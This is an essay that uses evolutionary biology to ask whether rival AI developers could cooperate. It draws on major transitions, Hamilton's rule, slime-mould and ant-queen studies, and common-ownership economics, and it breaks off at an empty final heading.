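# Fraternal and egalitarian major transitions, and cooperation among unrelated AI developers

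## Two ways separate units have merged into one organism

In evolutionary biology, a major transition is an event after which living things that once reproduced alone can reproduce only as parts of a larger individual with little conflict inside it. Animals and cells with nuclei both arose this way. Biologists call a transition fraternal if the units that join are similar and related, and egalitarian if they are unlike and unrelated. The distinction bears on whether the companies competing to build artificial intelligence (AI), or the states behind them, could ever cooperate as closely as the parts of an organism do, and what would have to be in place first.

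### Animals and mitochondria

An animal begins as one cell, which divides repeatedly. The daughter cells stay attached and form a body whose cells all carry the same genes, apart from new mutations. The distant ancestors of animals were single cells that separated after dividing, until at some point the daughter cells began to stay together.

Researchers still argue about what the last single-celled ancestor of animals looked like and how it behaved, which *A unicellular relative links aggregative multicellularity to animal origins* (2026) counts among the most contentious questions about the transition. *Clonal-aggregative multicellularity tuned by salinity in a choanoflagellate* (2026) notes that animal bodies form purely from cells that stay together after division. But the choanoflagellate it describes, one of the single-celled organisms most closely related to animals, can build sheets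 of cells either by division or by aggregation, in which separate cells come together. The wider pattern is better established. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) compared the groups whose cells can no longer live apart, including animals, fungi, green plants, and red and brown algae. In all of them, the body forms from daughter cells that stick together after division. Many species aggregate, but aggregation has led only to part-time multicellularity.

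Mitochondria, the compartments that convert energy for the cell, descend from a bacterium that began living inside another cell about two billion years ago, according to *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, 2026). The other cell was a relative of the archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria. Biologists call the larger partner in such an association the host and the partner living in or on it the symbiont, or endosymbiont if it lives inside the host's cells.

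This merger seems to have happened only once. A rival hypothesis held that the Metamonada, a group of single-celled organisms with much reduced mitochondria, got theirs from a different bacterium. If so, the group should have few genes from the alphaproteobacteria, the usual source of mitochondria. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* (2026) examined 97 proteins found only in the reduced organelles and identified 14 protein families that appear related to those of alphaproteobacteria. None of the 14 was found in a subgroup that lacks the organelle. These results are consistent with a single origin but do not prove it.

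Biologists disagree about how much of the modern cell existed before the bacterium arrived. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) used a molecular clock, which estimates ages from accumulated changes in gene sequences and is calibrated with fossils. They dated old gene duplications in 135 gene families and concluded that the partnership was probably under way by about 2.2 billion years ago. By then 85 per cent of the duplicated genes of archaeal origin were already in place, which suggests that the host had an internal skeleton, a system of membranes and a nucleus. Chen and colleagues find the same order of events using a different measure. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (2026) presents the opposing view that the mitochondrion triggered the rise of cellular complexity. In support of that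 view, nobody has found a living nucleated cell whose ancestors never had mitochondria. No intermediate forms survive to settle the dispute. If the host was already complex when the bacterium arrived, the most famous egalitarian transition began between partners of very unequal complexity.

### What counts as a major transition

West and colleagues define a major transition by two conditions. The first is mutual dependence: units that could once replicate on their own can now replicate only as part of the larger whole. The second is negligible conflict: the units conflict so little that a biologist can treat the group as a single individual whose parts all work towards its reproduction.

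Applying both conditions takes some judgement. Every organism depends on others in some way (a lion needs zebras, and zebras need grass), so the question is whether the members of a specified group could reproduce if the group broke up. Dependence can also end, as at least one free-living single-celled species appears to have lost its mitochondria entirely. Conflict can be negligible over some matters but sharp over others. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, a colony forages and clears its refuse as one unit, but the queen and workers conflict over how much to invest in males and how much in females.

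In this account, a transition has two steps. First a cooperative group forms. Then the group becomes more cohesive as its members take on different tasks, come to depend on one another and develop signals that coordinate the whole. The two routes differ in when specialization happens. Members of different species are already specialized when they meet, but cells of one species start out identical and can specialize only after they form a group, so specialization cannot explain why that group formed.

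West and colleagues acknowledge that biologists understand how groups form far better than how they transform, and they found almost no research on why partners lose abilities they once had. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, prefers three stages, with maintenance between formation and transformation. The extra stage is useful because a group can form readily and still fall apart. Bourke's main disagreement is with the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, who argues that conflict had almost no part in starting these transitions because the groups that made them had none to resolve. Bourke agrees about the first animals, whose cells were genetically identical, but not about insect colonies, where a worker's interests can differ from the queen's, for instance over who replaces her. On either view, how a group forms determines how much conflict it must later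 contain.

### Queller's table

The biologist David Queller compared the two routes in a short table in 1997 and returned to the table in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions* (2000). The slides of his lecture *Liberté, egalité, fraternité* also include most of it.

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Nucleus and organelles in a cell, genes in a chromosome |
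| Units | Like, exchangeable | Unlike, not exchangeable |
| Reproductive division of labour | Yes | No |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| Control of conflicts | Kinship | Mutual dependence |
| Greatest hurdle | Finding an initial advantage | Controlling conflict |

The units in a fraternal transition start out interchangeable, so any cell in an early clump could have done its neighbour's work. This isn't true of egalitarian transitions, where a mitochondrion, for example, could never have done the work of a nucleus.

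Reproductive division of labour means that some members breed and others do not. In an animal, only eggs and sperm leave descendants, while skin and liver cells die with the body. Most worker bees likewise raise the queen's offspring instead of their own. A sterile helper can still pass on copies of its genes through the relatives it helps, and Hamilton's rule gives the conditions under which natural selection favours such help. An unrelated partner has no such indirect route, so every partner in an egalitarian transition has to keep reproducing, as the nucleus and mitochondria both do each time a cell lineage continues. "Egalitarian" refers only to this shared reproduction, not to equal size or power. Chen and colleagues report that in humans and yeast, genes in the host's nucleus now encode about 99 per cent of the mitochondrion's proteins. The names can mislead, because most members of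 fraternal groups have no offspring.

The row on initial advantage covers why the units joined. Units of the same kind benefit from being in a group: a clump of cells may be harder for a predator to eat, or may disperse its offspring better. Those benefits have to be enough until specialization evolves. Units of different kinds can benefit each other from the start, because each can already do something the other cannot.

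Biologists differ slightly on what controls conflict between unrelated partners. Queller's slides list mutual dependence, while Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, lists fairness in reproduction. The difference matters because two partners that cannot live apart may still compete over which leaves more copies of itself, unless something ties their reproduction together. *Evolutionary Connectionism*, a paper that compares evolution with learning algorithms, describes the traits that create this tie. In fraternal transitions, traits evolve that raise relatedness within the group, such as starting each new group from very few members. In egalitarian transitions, traits evolve that cause partners to be inherited together. A symbiont that each host once picked up from its surroundings or from other hosts (horizontal transmission) comes to pass from parent to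 offspring (vertical transmission), which joins two lines of descent into one.

Kinship also plays some part in egalitarian mergers, which work best when the symbionts within a host are related to each other. A host cell usually contains many mitochondria, and Queller lists "same organelles in cells" among his fraternal examples. West and colleagues argue more generally that a symbiont that helps its host also benefits every other symbiont in that host. If those others are unrelated to it, a strain that takes the benefit without helping can spread.

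The last row follows from the others. Related units start with little conflict between them, but they all do the same thing, so it is hard to see what the first small group gained by staying together. Unrelated units with complementary abilities have an immediate reason to join, but no shared genes to keep them from exploiting each other.

### Cooperation that stopped short

Major transitions are rare, although cooperation is common in nature. West and colleagues list nine cases of cooperation that have not led to a major transition, and seven of them meet neither condition.

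The slime mould *Dictyostelium* is the best-known case. Its amoebae live as single cells until food runs short, then gather into a slug that becomes a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die, and the spores disperse. The slug closely resembles an organism but fails both tests. The amoebae can go many generations without forming one, so they do not depend on it, and because unrelated cells can end up in the same slug, natural selection favours cheats. Legumes and rhizobia, soil bacteria that supply the plant with nitrogen from nodules on its roots, fail the same two tests. The plant can grow without the bacteria, and bacteria that take its sugars and give little back persist, even though the plant sends more resources to better suppliers. On this list, human societies also fail both tests, but other biologists, including Szathmáry, dispute that.

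The remaining two cases each fail only one condition, which shows that one can hold without the other. Some aphids live in colonies with negligible conflict, yet a breeding aphid can manage without her helpers. *Melipona* bees cannot do without their colonies, but between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than the colony can use. Queller notes in his lecture that workers behead nearly all of the surplus within a day.

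West and colleagues argue that the benefit of cooperating, however large, is not enough to cause a major transition. It can bring a group together and keep its members helping one another, but a transition also requires their interests to be very nearly the same, and a large benefit does not make them so. The evidence is strong within species, where insects and cells have formed cooperative groups many times. For mergers between species, West and colleagues have fewer cases and, as they acknowledge, no formal theory of what removes conflict.

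A more recent scheme gives the near misses a finer grading. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, separate two things that the word "organism" tends to run together. A unit has a physiological component if it works as one integrated, self-maintaining system. It has an evolutionary component if it forms a line of descent on which natural selection can act. Asking where each component sits yields six types:

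- Type I has a working physiology and no descendants. A mule is the standard example.
- Type II forms a line of descent but relies on others for its physiology, as a virus does.
- Type III has both, like a free-living bacterium.
- Type IV is a cluster of type III units that remain able to live and reproduce apart, such as the bobtail squid and its luminous bacteria.
- Type V works as one body while its members keep separate lines of descent. The slime-mould slug belongs here.
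- Type VI has one physiology and one line of descent. Examples are an animal, a honeybee colony, and an aphid with the *Buchnera* bacteria it inherits from its mother.

A unit that reaches type VI has completed a major transition. The scheme places the slug closer to that point than its failure to meet either condition would suggest, because Wilmsen and Kost classify each stage of a life cycle separately, while West and colleagues assess the whole cycle. A unit's type can also change with its surroundings. Some bacteria that cannot make certain nutrients form clusters and feed one another. When those nutrients become plentiful in the water, the bacteria no longer depend on one another and the clusters may break up.

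Wilmsen and Kost also looked for units with one shared line of descent but several independent physiologies, the reverse of type V, and found none. They cautiously infer that partners may always merge their physiologies before they merge their reproduction.

### From organisms to AI developers

Applying these ideas to AI requires deciding what corresponds to the organism and what corresponds to its offspring. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers a union of people with machines. For cooperation among rivals, the relevant unit is instead the company or the state, and in particular the frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Such a unit can reproduce if it can fund and train the next generation of models. A developer that can do this only through a partner has lost the ability to reproduce alone,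 and is no longer independent in the relevant sense, even if it keeps its name, offices and board.

On this reading, each leading lab is a type III unit, and a safety pact between labs would create at most a type IV unit, a cluster whose members could all leave and carry on. To test symbionts, Wilmsen and Kost suggest swapping one partner for another and measuring the harm, removing a partner to see whether the host survives, and comparing the partners' family trees to see whether they have descended together. Fairly direct counterparts for two companies would be to check whether either could replace the other with a different partner, whether either could train its next model alone, and whether their fortunes have risen and fallen together over several generations of models.

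The analogy is loose in places. A company passes staff, code, data and money from one model to the next rather than copying itself, so "generation" is only a convenient term. A deeper difference is that companies and governments can plan ahead. As West and colleagues point out, a host evolves a way to suppress competition among its symbionts only if doing so benefits the host immediately, not because it would produce better partners later. Companies and governments can sign an agreement for its effects in ten years. They can also pool their revenues by contract while running separate operations, which is roughly the arrangement that Wilmsen and Kost looked for in nature and did not find. Firms may therefore be able to take a route that cells cannot, and biological evidence against that route should count for less.

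A more specific difficulty is that rival labs fit neither column of Queller's table. They train the same general kind of model, by similar methods, for many of the same customers, so any advantage from joining would come from scale, as in the fraternal column. But they are not related in any sense that would make one lab's success count as another's, so their problem of controlling conflict belongs in the egalitarian column. They lack both the complementary skills that the mitochondrion's ancestor and its host could trade and the kinship that limited conflict among the first animal cells. They therefore face both of Queller's hurdles at once.

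## The kin route, and what could stand in for relatedness between companies

In 1964, the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how much help kinship can justify. If something else could take the place of shared genes in his calculation, it might lead rival companies to cooperate, as kinship does with cells.

### Hamilton's rule

Suppose a gene variant causes an animal to give up C offspring so that another animal can have B more. The variant loses copies through its bearer and gains copies through the recipient, if the recipient carries it too. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry it. Under Hamilton's rule, the variant spreads if rB is greater than C. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so a variant that causes an animal to give up one offspring spreads if a sibling has more than two extra as a result.

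Relatedness, r, measures how much more common a variant is in its bearer's group than chance would predict. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, write r as (q − p)/(1 − p), where p is the variant's frequency in the whole population and q is its frequency in the bearer's group. If groups form at random, q equals p and r is zero, however common the variant is.

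The philosopher Jonathan Birch reaches the same rule from game theory. Birch (2012), in *Collective Action in the Fraternal Transitions*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does. He then adds to each player's payoff r times the payoff of the other:

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | (B − C)(1 + r) | rB − C |
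| **Refuse** | B − rC | 0 |

In both columns, the payoff from helping minus the payoff from refusing is rB − C. When r is zero, the difference is −C, so refusing is always better. But r need not come from genes. Any arrangement that gave one player a fixed fraction of the other's payoff would change the game in the same way.

The cells of an animal have an r of 1, apart from new mutations, so a cell should help whenever B exceeds C. A liver cell passes on more copies of its genes by staying sterile if its work lets the body produce more eggs or sperm than the number of offspring the cell could have produced alone.

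To find when a group also has negligible conflict, West and colleagues compare a helper's relatedness to the young it could help raise with its relatedness to its own young. If the two are equal, they cancel out, leaving only B and C, and every helper favours whatever produces the most young. Both are 1 in a clone. In a family whose mother mates with one male for life, both are 1/2, so a sibling is worth as much to a worker as its own offspring.

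### Why bodies start from one cell

Mutations could still wreck a clone if they built up over the generations. A mutation in a growing body might make a cell skip its share of the work and end up among the eggs or sperm. The mutant does well within that body because its neighbours are still working. But an egg that carries the mutation grows into a body in which every cell carries it, so the mutants have no cooperators to exploit and the body does badly. Starting from a single cell restores relatedness each generation and limits the mutant's advantage to one generation.

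Slime moulds lack this protection, since their amoebae gather from the surrounding soil. *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2011) describes an experiment in which Joan Strassmann, David Queller and Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick tested what happens when cells keep mixing. They grew 24 lines of *Dictyostelium* for 30 rounds, each time harvesting the spores and spreading about a million of them on a new plate, so any mutant kept meeting cells it could exploit. They then mixed the descendants with their ancestors in equal numbers. In 18 of the 24 lines, according to slides by Strassmann, the descendants cheated the ancestor, taking significantly more than their share of the spores. About a third of the descendants they grew as pure clones could no longer form a fruiting body, the stalk with its ball of spores, and could survive only by exploiting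 others.

To find out how often such cheats arise, the same laboratory maintained 90 more lines, repeatedly restarting each from a single amoeba picked at random so that selection could not remove harmful mutations. None of the lines lost the ability to fruit. This result put an upper limit on the mutation rate, which the researchers used to calculate that a colony grown from one cell could reach the size of a blue whale without cheats causing it to collapse.

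Wild slime moulds are much closer to clones than their way of gathering suggests. Gilbert and colleagues typed 1,039 spores from 75 wild fruiting bodies and found that 69 of the bodies contained a single clone. Average relatedness was 0.975. They also studied a laboratory mutant that outcompetes normal cells in mixtures but produces few or no spores alone, and estimated that it could invade only where relatedness was below about 0.25. All 3,316 wild spores they grew developed normally. High relatedness therefore keeps the worst cheats out, but it has not made the slime mould an organism in the full sense, perhaps because nothing in its life cycle guarantees that relatedness stays high.

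Neither slime-mould study let the same species evolve at high and at low relatedness under otherwise equal conditions. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, came close with a fungus, *Neurospora crassa*, whose threads normally fuse with their neighbours'. In eight lines the threads could fuse, so each line formed one shared colony. The other eight came from a mutant strain that cannot fuse, so each spore grew its own colony. After 31 rounds, spore production had fallen threefold on average in the lines that fused and had not changed significantly in the others.

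All the fused lines contained cheats, which gained mostly by reducing the output of the strains around them. When the researchers paired three of the cheats with a strain that the cheats could not fuse with, the cheats lost their advantage. Their poor growth alone should have made them fall behind, but they did not, perhaps because they were living partly on nutrients that their neighbours leaked. Cheats and cooperators still coexisted in seven of the eight lines after 41 rounds, so low relatedness had damaged cooperation without abolishing it.

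But cheating does not explain everything that happens at low relatedness. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild slime-mould strains. One strain took over every population at high relatedness and three dominated at low relatedness, but differences in cheating did not explain which strains won.

### The record of past transitions

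These experiments show that mixing strangers can spoil cooperation, but they cannot show that the historical transitions needed relatives. For bodies, the comparative evidence is the pattern already described, in which obligate multicellularity arose only where daughter cells stayed together. However, *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, a comparison of 139 species, found that every lineage that became multicellular in water forms groups from cells that stay attached, while two-thirds of those that did so on land form them from separate cells that come together. Life in water may therefore explain some of what biologists attribute to clonality, although fungi are clonal and arose on land.

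In insects, the evidence concerns how many males a queen mates with. Biologists call a society eusocial if some of its members give up breeding to help others breed. If a queen mates with one male, her workers' average relatedness to their siblings is 1/2, the same as to their own offspring, so any gain in efficiency from raising siblings instead is enough to favor helping. If she mates with two males who father equal shares of her brood, average relatedness to siblings drops to 3/8, and a worker must raise four siblings to match three offspring of her own.

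Hughes et al. (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, used mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants, along with their family tree, to infer how their ancestors mated. Ancestral females mated with a single male in all eight eusocial lineages they could examine. Queens with more than two effective mates occurred only in lineages whose workers had lost the ability to mate, and so could no longer leave to breed on their own. In this group at least, close relatedness seems to have come before workers were irreversibly committed to the colony.

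The biologist E. O. Wilson objected, in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, that the study lacked data on many lineages that never became eusocial. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* adds that if most ancestral species in the group mated only once, the ancestors of the eusocial ones would probably have done so too, whether or not single mating helped eusociality evolve. The same method would show that all eight lineages began with the sex-determination system that bees, wasps and ants share, but that alone would not show that the system caused eusociality. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, though it does not explain the timing of multiple mating.

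Mathematical models have not settled the matter either. In simulations reported in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs 2011), helping often spread faster when females mated several times, because a varied brood was more likely to include at least one helper. Another analysis found no consistent effect of monogamy on worker sterility. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* (Davies and Gardner 2018) reworked that analysis to include genes with intermediate effects and concluded that monogamy does promote sterility. A more recent model, in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, allows eusociality with two or even three mates if colonies are productive enough. But at the productivity the same study measured in the wasp *Polistes gallicus*, eusociality would have required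 single mating.

Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, dismisses a rival to his monogamy account, in which mothers create helpers by underfeeding them, because he says it describes situations that have not occurred in nature. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, call monogamy necessary but not sufficient, and say the same of the single-cell start in multicellular bodies. The evidence fits that position fairly well for the transitions that took place, but other routes remain possible in theory.

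Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Wilson went further in 2010, using their own model to argue that relatedness is a consequence of social life and does not drive its evolution. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, point out that in the simpler version of that model every helper was genetically identical to the mother she helped, so relatedness never varied. They kept the equations but let some offspring move between nests before deciding whether to help. As relatedness fell, helpers had to provide a larger benefit for eusociality to evolve. At zero relatedness it did not evolve even when helpers raised the queen's birth rate a thousandfold. Queller has long championed kin selection, but this test answers his opponents' claim using their own method.

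The same paper also reports that eusociality evolved far more easily when the mother's genes decided whether the young stayed to help, and that low relatedness made it easier still. A queen who can compel help does not need to be related to her helpers, but relatedness is essential when the helpers choose. This result matters more for companies because an independent AI developer chooses for itself whether to hold back.

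### Shared ancestry and shared ideals

Frontier developers have ancestors in common. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and most leading language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Some developers also release their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and other firms build on them. These links resemble descent, but they don't favor helping a rival the way relatedness, r, favors helping kin. When an animal helps its kin, the gene that causes the help is the same gene that the recipient passes on. The transformer doesn't determine whether Anthropic delays a model, and the people who make that decision don't benefit from a rival using the same design.

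A method that every lab uses would not count as relatedness even under the biological definition, because the relatedness coefficient, r, measures only resemblance above the population average. Released weights can give two firms a shared interest if one pays the other for a licence, but that interest comes from the payment and not from their models' shared ancestry.

Shared ideals are a closer substitute for relatedness. The people who run one lab may sincerely value careful work at another and give it some weight in their decisions. The economist Francis Edgeworth described such a weight in 1881 as a coefficient of effective sympathy, and in a single decision it acts as r does in Birch's table. But a lab that gives up revenue so that a rival can gain then has less to spend on its next model, and its approval of the rival does not replace the money. A lab that does this repeatedly will lose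 ground to less sympathetic competitors. Shared ideals can also work against cooperation. If two labs both believe the most careful developer should lead, each may see that as a reason to stay ahead of the other.

### Common ownership

An investor who owns part of two rival companies makes money when either one does. Suppose firm A, acting for its investors, maximizes its own profit plus λ times firm B's profit. Then λ takes the place of relatedness, r. If a delay lowers A's profit by 3 and raises B's by 10, A's objective changes by −3 + 10λ, so A should delay only if λ is greater than 0.3.

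The standard version of this model comes from the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop, in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). They assumed that a firm's managers maximize a weighted sum of what its shareholders earn from all their holdings, with more weight on shareholders who have more control. This gives

λ = Σ(control of A × share of B) / Σ(control of A × share of A),

where each sum runs over all of A's shareholders.

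Suppose control is proportional to shareholding. A fund owns 10 per cent of both firms, a founder owns 30 per cent of A and none of B, and the remaining shareholders are too small to affect the result. The numerator is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the denominator is 0.01 for the fund plus 0.09 for the founder, so λ is 0.1 and the delay is not worthwhile. If the founder sells to thousands of small shareholders, λ rises to 1, because the fund is now the only large shareholder, although it still owns just a tenth of each firm. A λ of 1 is hard to believe of real managers, and it shows how much the result depends on the assumption about control.

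λ also differs from r in some ways. It can exceed 1, if the fund owns more of B than of A, and A may give weight to B's profits while B gives none to A's.

Economists disagree about whether managers act on λ. The best-known evidence that they do is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), in which José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared fares on American airline routes as the overlap among the airlines' shareholders changed. They estimated that common ownership had raised fares by 3 to 7 per cent. O'Brien, with Pauline Kennedy and two others, used a different method in 2017 and found no such effect. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) traced the original correlation to the airlines' market shares, which the usual index of common ownership includes along with shareholdings. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu have defended their result, but such contested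 evidence is a weak basis for expecting investors to restrain a race between AI labs.

If λ worked as the model assumes, it would lead firms to do anything that raised their combined profits, whether that meant raising prices or delaying a release for safety. Competition authorities would object to either if the firms agreed on it. The firms would take harm to the public into account only to the extent that it reduced the value of the investors' holdings.

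Several investors now have money in more than one frontier developer:

- Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a further $50 billion from Amazon for itself, of which $35 billion depended on later conditions.
- Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI in the same round, having promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025.
- Microsoft, which then held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, promised Anthropic up to $5 billion in the same November deal.
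- MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI without publishing the size of each stake.

The investments are large, but most buy only small stakes. At the valuation OpenAI announced for the round, Nvidia's $30 billion would buy a little under 4 per cent of the company. Most of the control also belongs to others. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent. The big index funds own shares in both Meta and Alphabet, but in the O'Brien and Salop model a fund that cannot influence a firm's decisions adds nothing to λ.

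A direct stake in a rival avoids the problem of control, because the firm that makes the decision also receives the gain. Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to court documents that the *New York Times* reported in March 2025. In the example above, Google would recover 1.4 of the 3 it lost by delaying. Microsoft, with 27 per cent of OpenAI, would recover 2.7 from a delay that helped OpenAI, which is still slightly less than the 3 it lost. Neither stake gives the smaller company a reason to hold back for the larger one.

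Nothing restores λ between one generation of models and the next, either. A new animal starts from one cell, which returns r among its cells to 1. But a lab that needs money for its next model raises it from whichever investors offer good terms, and they may own no stake in its rivals. In this way a funding round resembles the gathering of slime-mould amoebae, which can bring unrelated cells together.

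Calculating λ for each pair of labs also assumes that one lab's delay has a definite value to another. Birch shows why this assumption can fail in a group. Many tasks in an insect colony succeed only if several workers take part, and no simple rule divides credit for the benefit among them. If every contribution is essential, crediting each worker with the difference it made counts the whole benefit once per worker. A safety delay may have the same structure. If one of four labs waits and the other three don't, the benefit may be close to zero, and then no value of λ up to 1 would justify the delay.

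## Unrelated ant queens and temporary truces between rival labs

Some unrelated ant queens start colonies together without specializing in different tasks, which puts them in much the same position as rival AI labs. The queens cooperate to dig a nest and raise their first young, but in most of these species they then fight until only one is left.

### Founding a nest with strangers

Queens of most ant species start colonies alone. Bernasconi and Strassmann (1999), in *Cooperation among unrelated individuals*, reviewed the exceptions, about a dozen genera in which queens who could manage alone often share a nest. Young queens mate in large swarms and then drop to the ground, where they have almost no chance of finding a sister. Genetic tests in two desert species, *Messor pergandei* and *Acromyrmex versicolor*, showed that nestmates were unrelated. Field surveys give an idea of how common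 sharing is:

| Species | Queens per nest | Average | Nests with more than one queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Solenopsis invicta* (fire ant) | 1–17 | 1.1–3.4 | 48% |
| *Messor pergandei* | 1–6 | 1.6 | 49% |
| *Acromyrmex versicolor* | 1–16 | 2.5 | 56% |
| *Lasius niger* (black garden ant) | 1–5 | 1.3 | 18% |

The fire-ant averages come from seven mating flights. The number of queens per nest also varies by location. In a separate survey of *M. pergandei* at 19 sites, the average ranged from 1.0 to 7.4, and at some sites every queen nested alone.

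In most of these species, the queens seal themselves in and don't forage until their first workers mature. They feed the larvae from their own fat and protein, and from the wing muscles they no longer need. Each queen's reserves are limited, so two can usually produce more workers than one. In *A. versicolor*, the known exception, queens forage during founding, and a queen who specializes in foraging does worse than her nestmates.

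A young colony needs workers mainly to survive raids by its neighbours. Workers from nearby new nests steal one another's brood, and this raiding can eliminate more than 90 per cent of nests long before any colony produces new queens. Single-queen colonies of *M. pergandei* did better in the raids when researchers added workers shortly before raiding began. Workers from mature colonies also destroy new nests. Raids are most intense where young nests are crowded, and fire-ant queens form larger groups when researchers release more of them in one area.

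Once the first workers emerge, they bring in food, so a queen no longer needs her partners' reserves, and she can have the whole colony to herself if she outlives them. *Unequal partitioning of reproduction and investment between cooperating queens* (Bernasconi, Krieger and Keller) describes how the fights that follow kill all but one of the fire-ant queens in a nest, and the losers leave no descendants.

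The queens compete before then too, though less openly. Fire-ant queens eat eggs when they nest in groups but not when they nest alone. In one field experiment, groups of ten fire-ant queens produced fewer workers in total than a single queen. In a field experiment with *M. pergandei*, queens died before the workers emerged in 84 per cent of shared nests.

Bernasconi and Keller, in *Phenotype and individual investment in cooperative foundress associations of the fire ant*, proposed that queens have a reason to hold back, because a queen who spends more of her reserves on the shared brood may be weaker in the final fight. They found that a queen loses less weight when she has a nestmate, regardless of how much brood there is. But when researchers changed how much weight queens lost, survival was unaffected. Larger queens lost less weight and won more often. The survivor is usually the mother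 of most of the workers, and *Fecundity determines the outcome of founding queen associations in ants* also links victory to laying more eggs. It is therefore far from clear that holding back helps a queen win.

### When joining pays

A queen who joins others gets a colony that is more likely to survive, but she is less likely to be the one who keeps it. Let S₁ be the chance that a colony with one queen survives, and Sₙ the chance for a colony with n queens. If exactly one queen outlives the fights and each has an equal chance, joining pays when

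Sₙ / n > S₁.

Suppose a lone queen's colony survives 5 per cent of the time and a colony founded by three queens survives 24 per cent of the time. Each of the three queens then has an 8 per cent chance of ending up with a living colony, which is better than her chance alone. If raids became rarer and lone queens survived 10 per cent of the time, a queen would do better alone, even though the shared colony would still be more than twice as likely to survive.

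A queen's strength also affects whether she should join. If she expects to win the fight with probability p, she has a 24p per cent chance in the same group, so she should join only if p is above about 21 per cent. Bernasconi and Strassmann conclude that unrelated queens will group only if the eventual winner is hard to predict at the start. This fits Strassmann's earlier observation, in *Altruism and relatedness at colony foundation in social insects* (1989), that related foundresses have rigid dominance hierarchies and unrelated ones have none. A subordinate sister still gains through her relatives' offspring, but an unrelated queen who knew she would lose would have no reason to stay.

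A newcomer can also gain by joining a group at the residents' expense. If pairs survive 18 per cent of the time, each member has a 9 per cent chance. A lone queen who joins a pair raises her own chance from 5 to 8 per cent and lowers each resident's from 9 to 8 per cent.

The field evidence for the inequality is patchy, partly because a colony with three queens must do more than three times as well as a colony with one, not just survive more often. *Desiccation limits recruitment in the pleometrotic desert seed‐harvester ant Veromessor pergandei*, which uses the other name for *M. pergandei*, describes two studies of the species at the same site with conflicting results. One found that colonies with two queens survived no better than colonies with one, while the other found that colonies with three did survive better. In fire ants, pairs had higher survival per queen than lone queens when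 mature colonies were the threat, but groups of four did not. Experiments that included brood raiding gave the opposite result.

Results are better for a related species, the tropical fire ant. *Strategies of the invasive tropical fire ant (Solenopsis geminata)* reports that groups of three and five queens reared on average five to seven times more worker pupae than lone queens, so groups produced at least as many per queen. The population was invasive and inbred, and part of some queens' brood developed into males, which do no work, so being alone was riskier than usual for a queen.

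In a reply to Bernasconi and Strassmann, the biologist Mark Brown suggested that an advantage in gathering food may explain why shared founding remains common. If so, the benefit of founding a nest together could continue after the workers emerge.

### Queens that stay together

Queens of the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus* start nests alone across most of the species' range. But *The foundress's dilemma* describes some populations in which two to fifty or more unrelated queens start a nest together, and the mature colony keeps two or more of them as breeders. These queens all keep reproducing, as the partners in an egalitarian transition must. They have not completed such a transition, because queens of the same species can still start nests alone.

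The main difference in behaviour is that these queens are less aggressive. Queens from the solitary populations are more likely to escalate a conflict when researchers force them to live together, and such fights often kill one queen or both. *The foundress's dilemma* attributes the lower aggression to group selection. An aggressive queen may do better than her nestmates, but groups with little aggression survive better than groups that fight.

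*Cooperation among unrelated ant queens provides persistent growth and survival benefits* reports that colonies with several queens continue to grow and survive better after the founding stage. This helps explain why queens would still benefit from peace once workers can feed the colony, which lower aggression doesn't explain. A small extension of the joining rule shows why this matters. Let Vₙ be the number of future offspring of a colony that keeps all n queens, and V₁ the number for a colony that keeps only the winner. A queen who shares equally gets Vₙ/n, while one who fights with an equal chance of winning expects V₁/n, so peace is better whenever Vₙ is greater than V₁. If everyone might die in the fight, peace is better even when Vₙ is slightly smaller.

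A strong queen has more reason to fight. If one of two queens expects to win 70 per cent of the time, she gains from sharing only if the shared colony produces more than 1.4 times as many offspring as a colony she rules alone. An alliance between unrelated partners therefore lasts only if they remain useful to one another and none of them is confident of winning.

### The truce of autumn 2026

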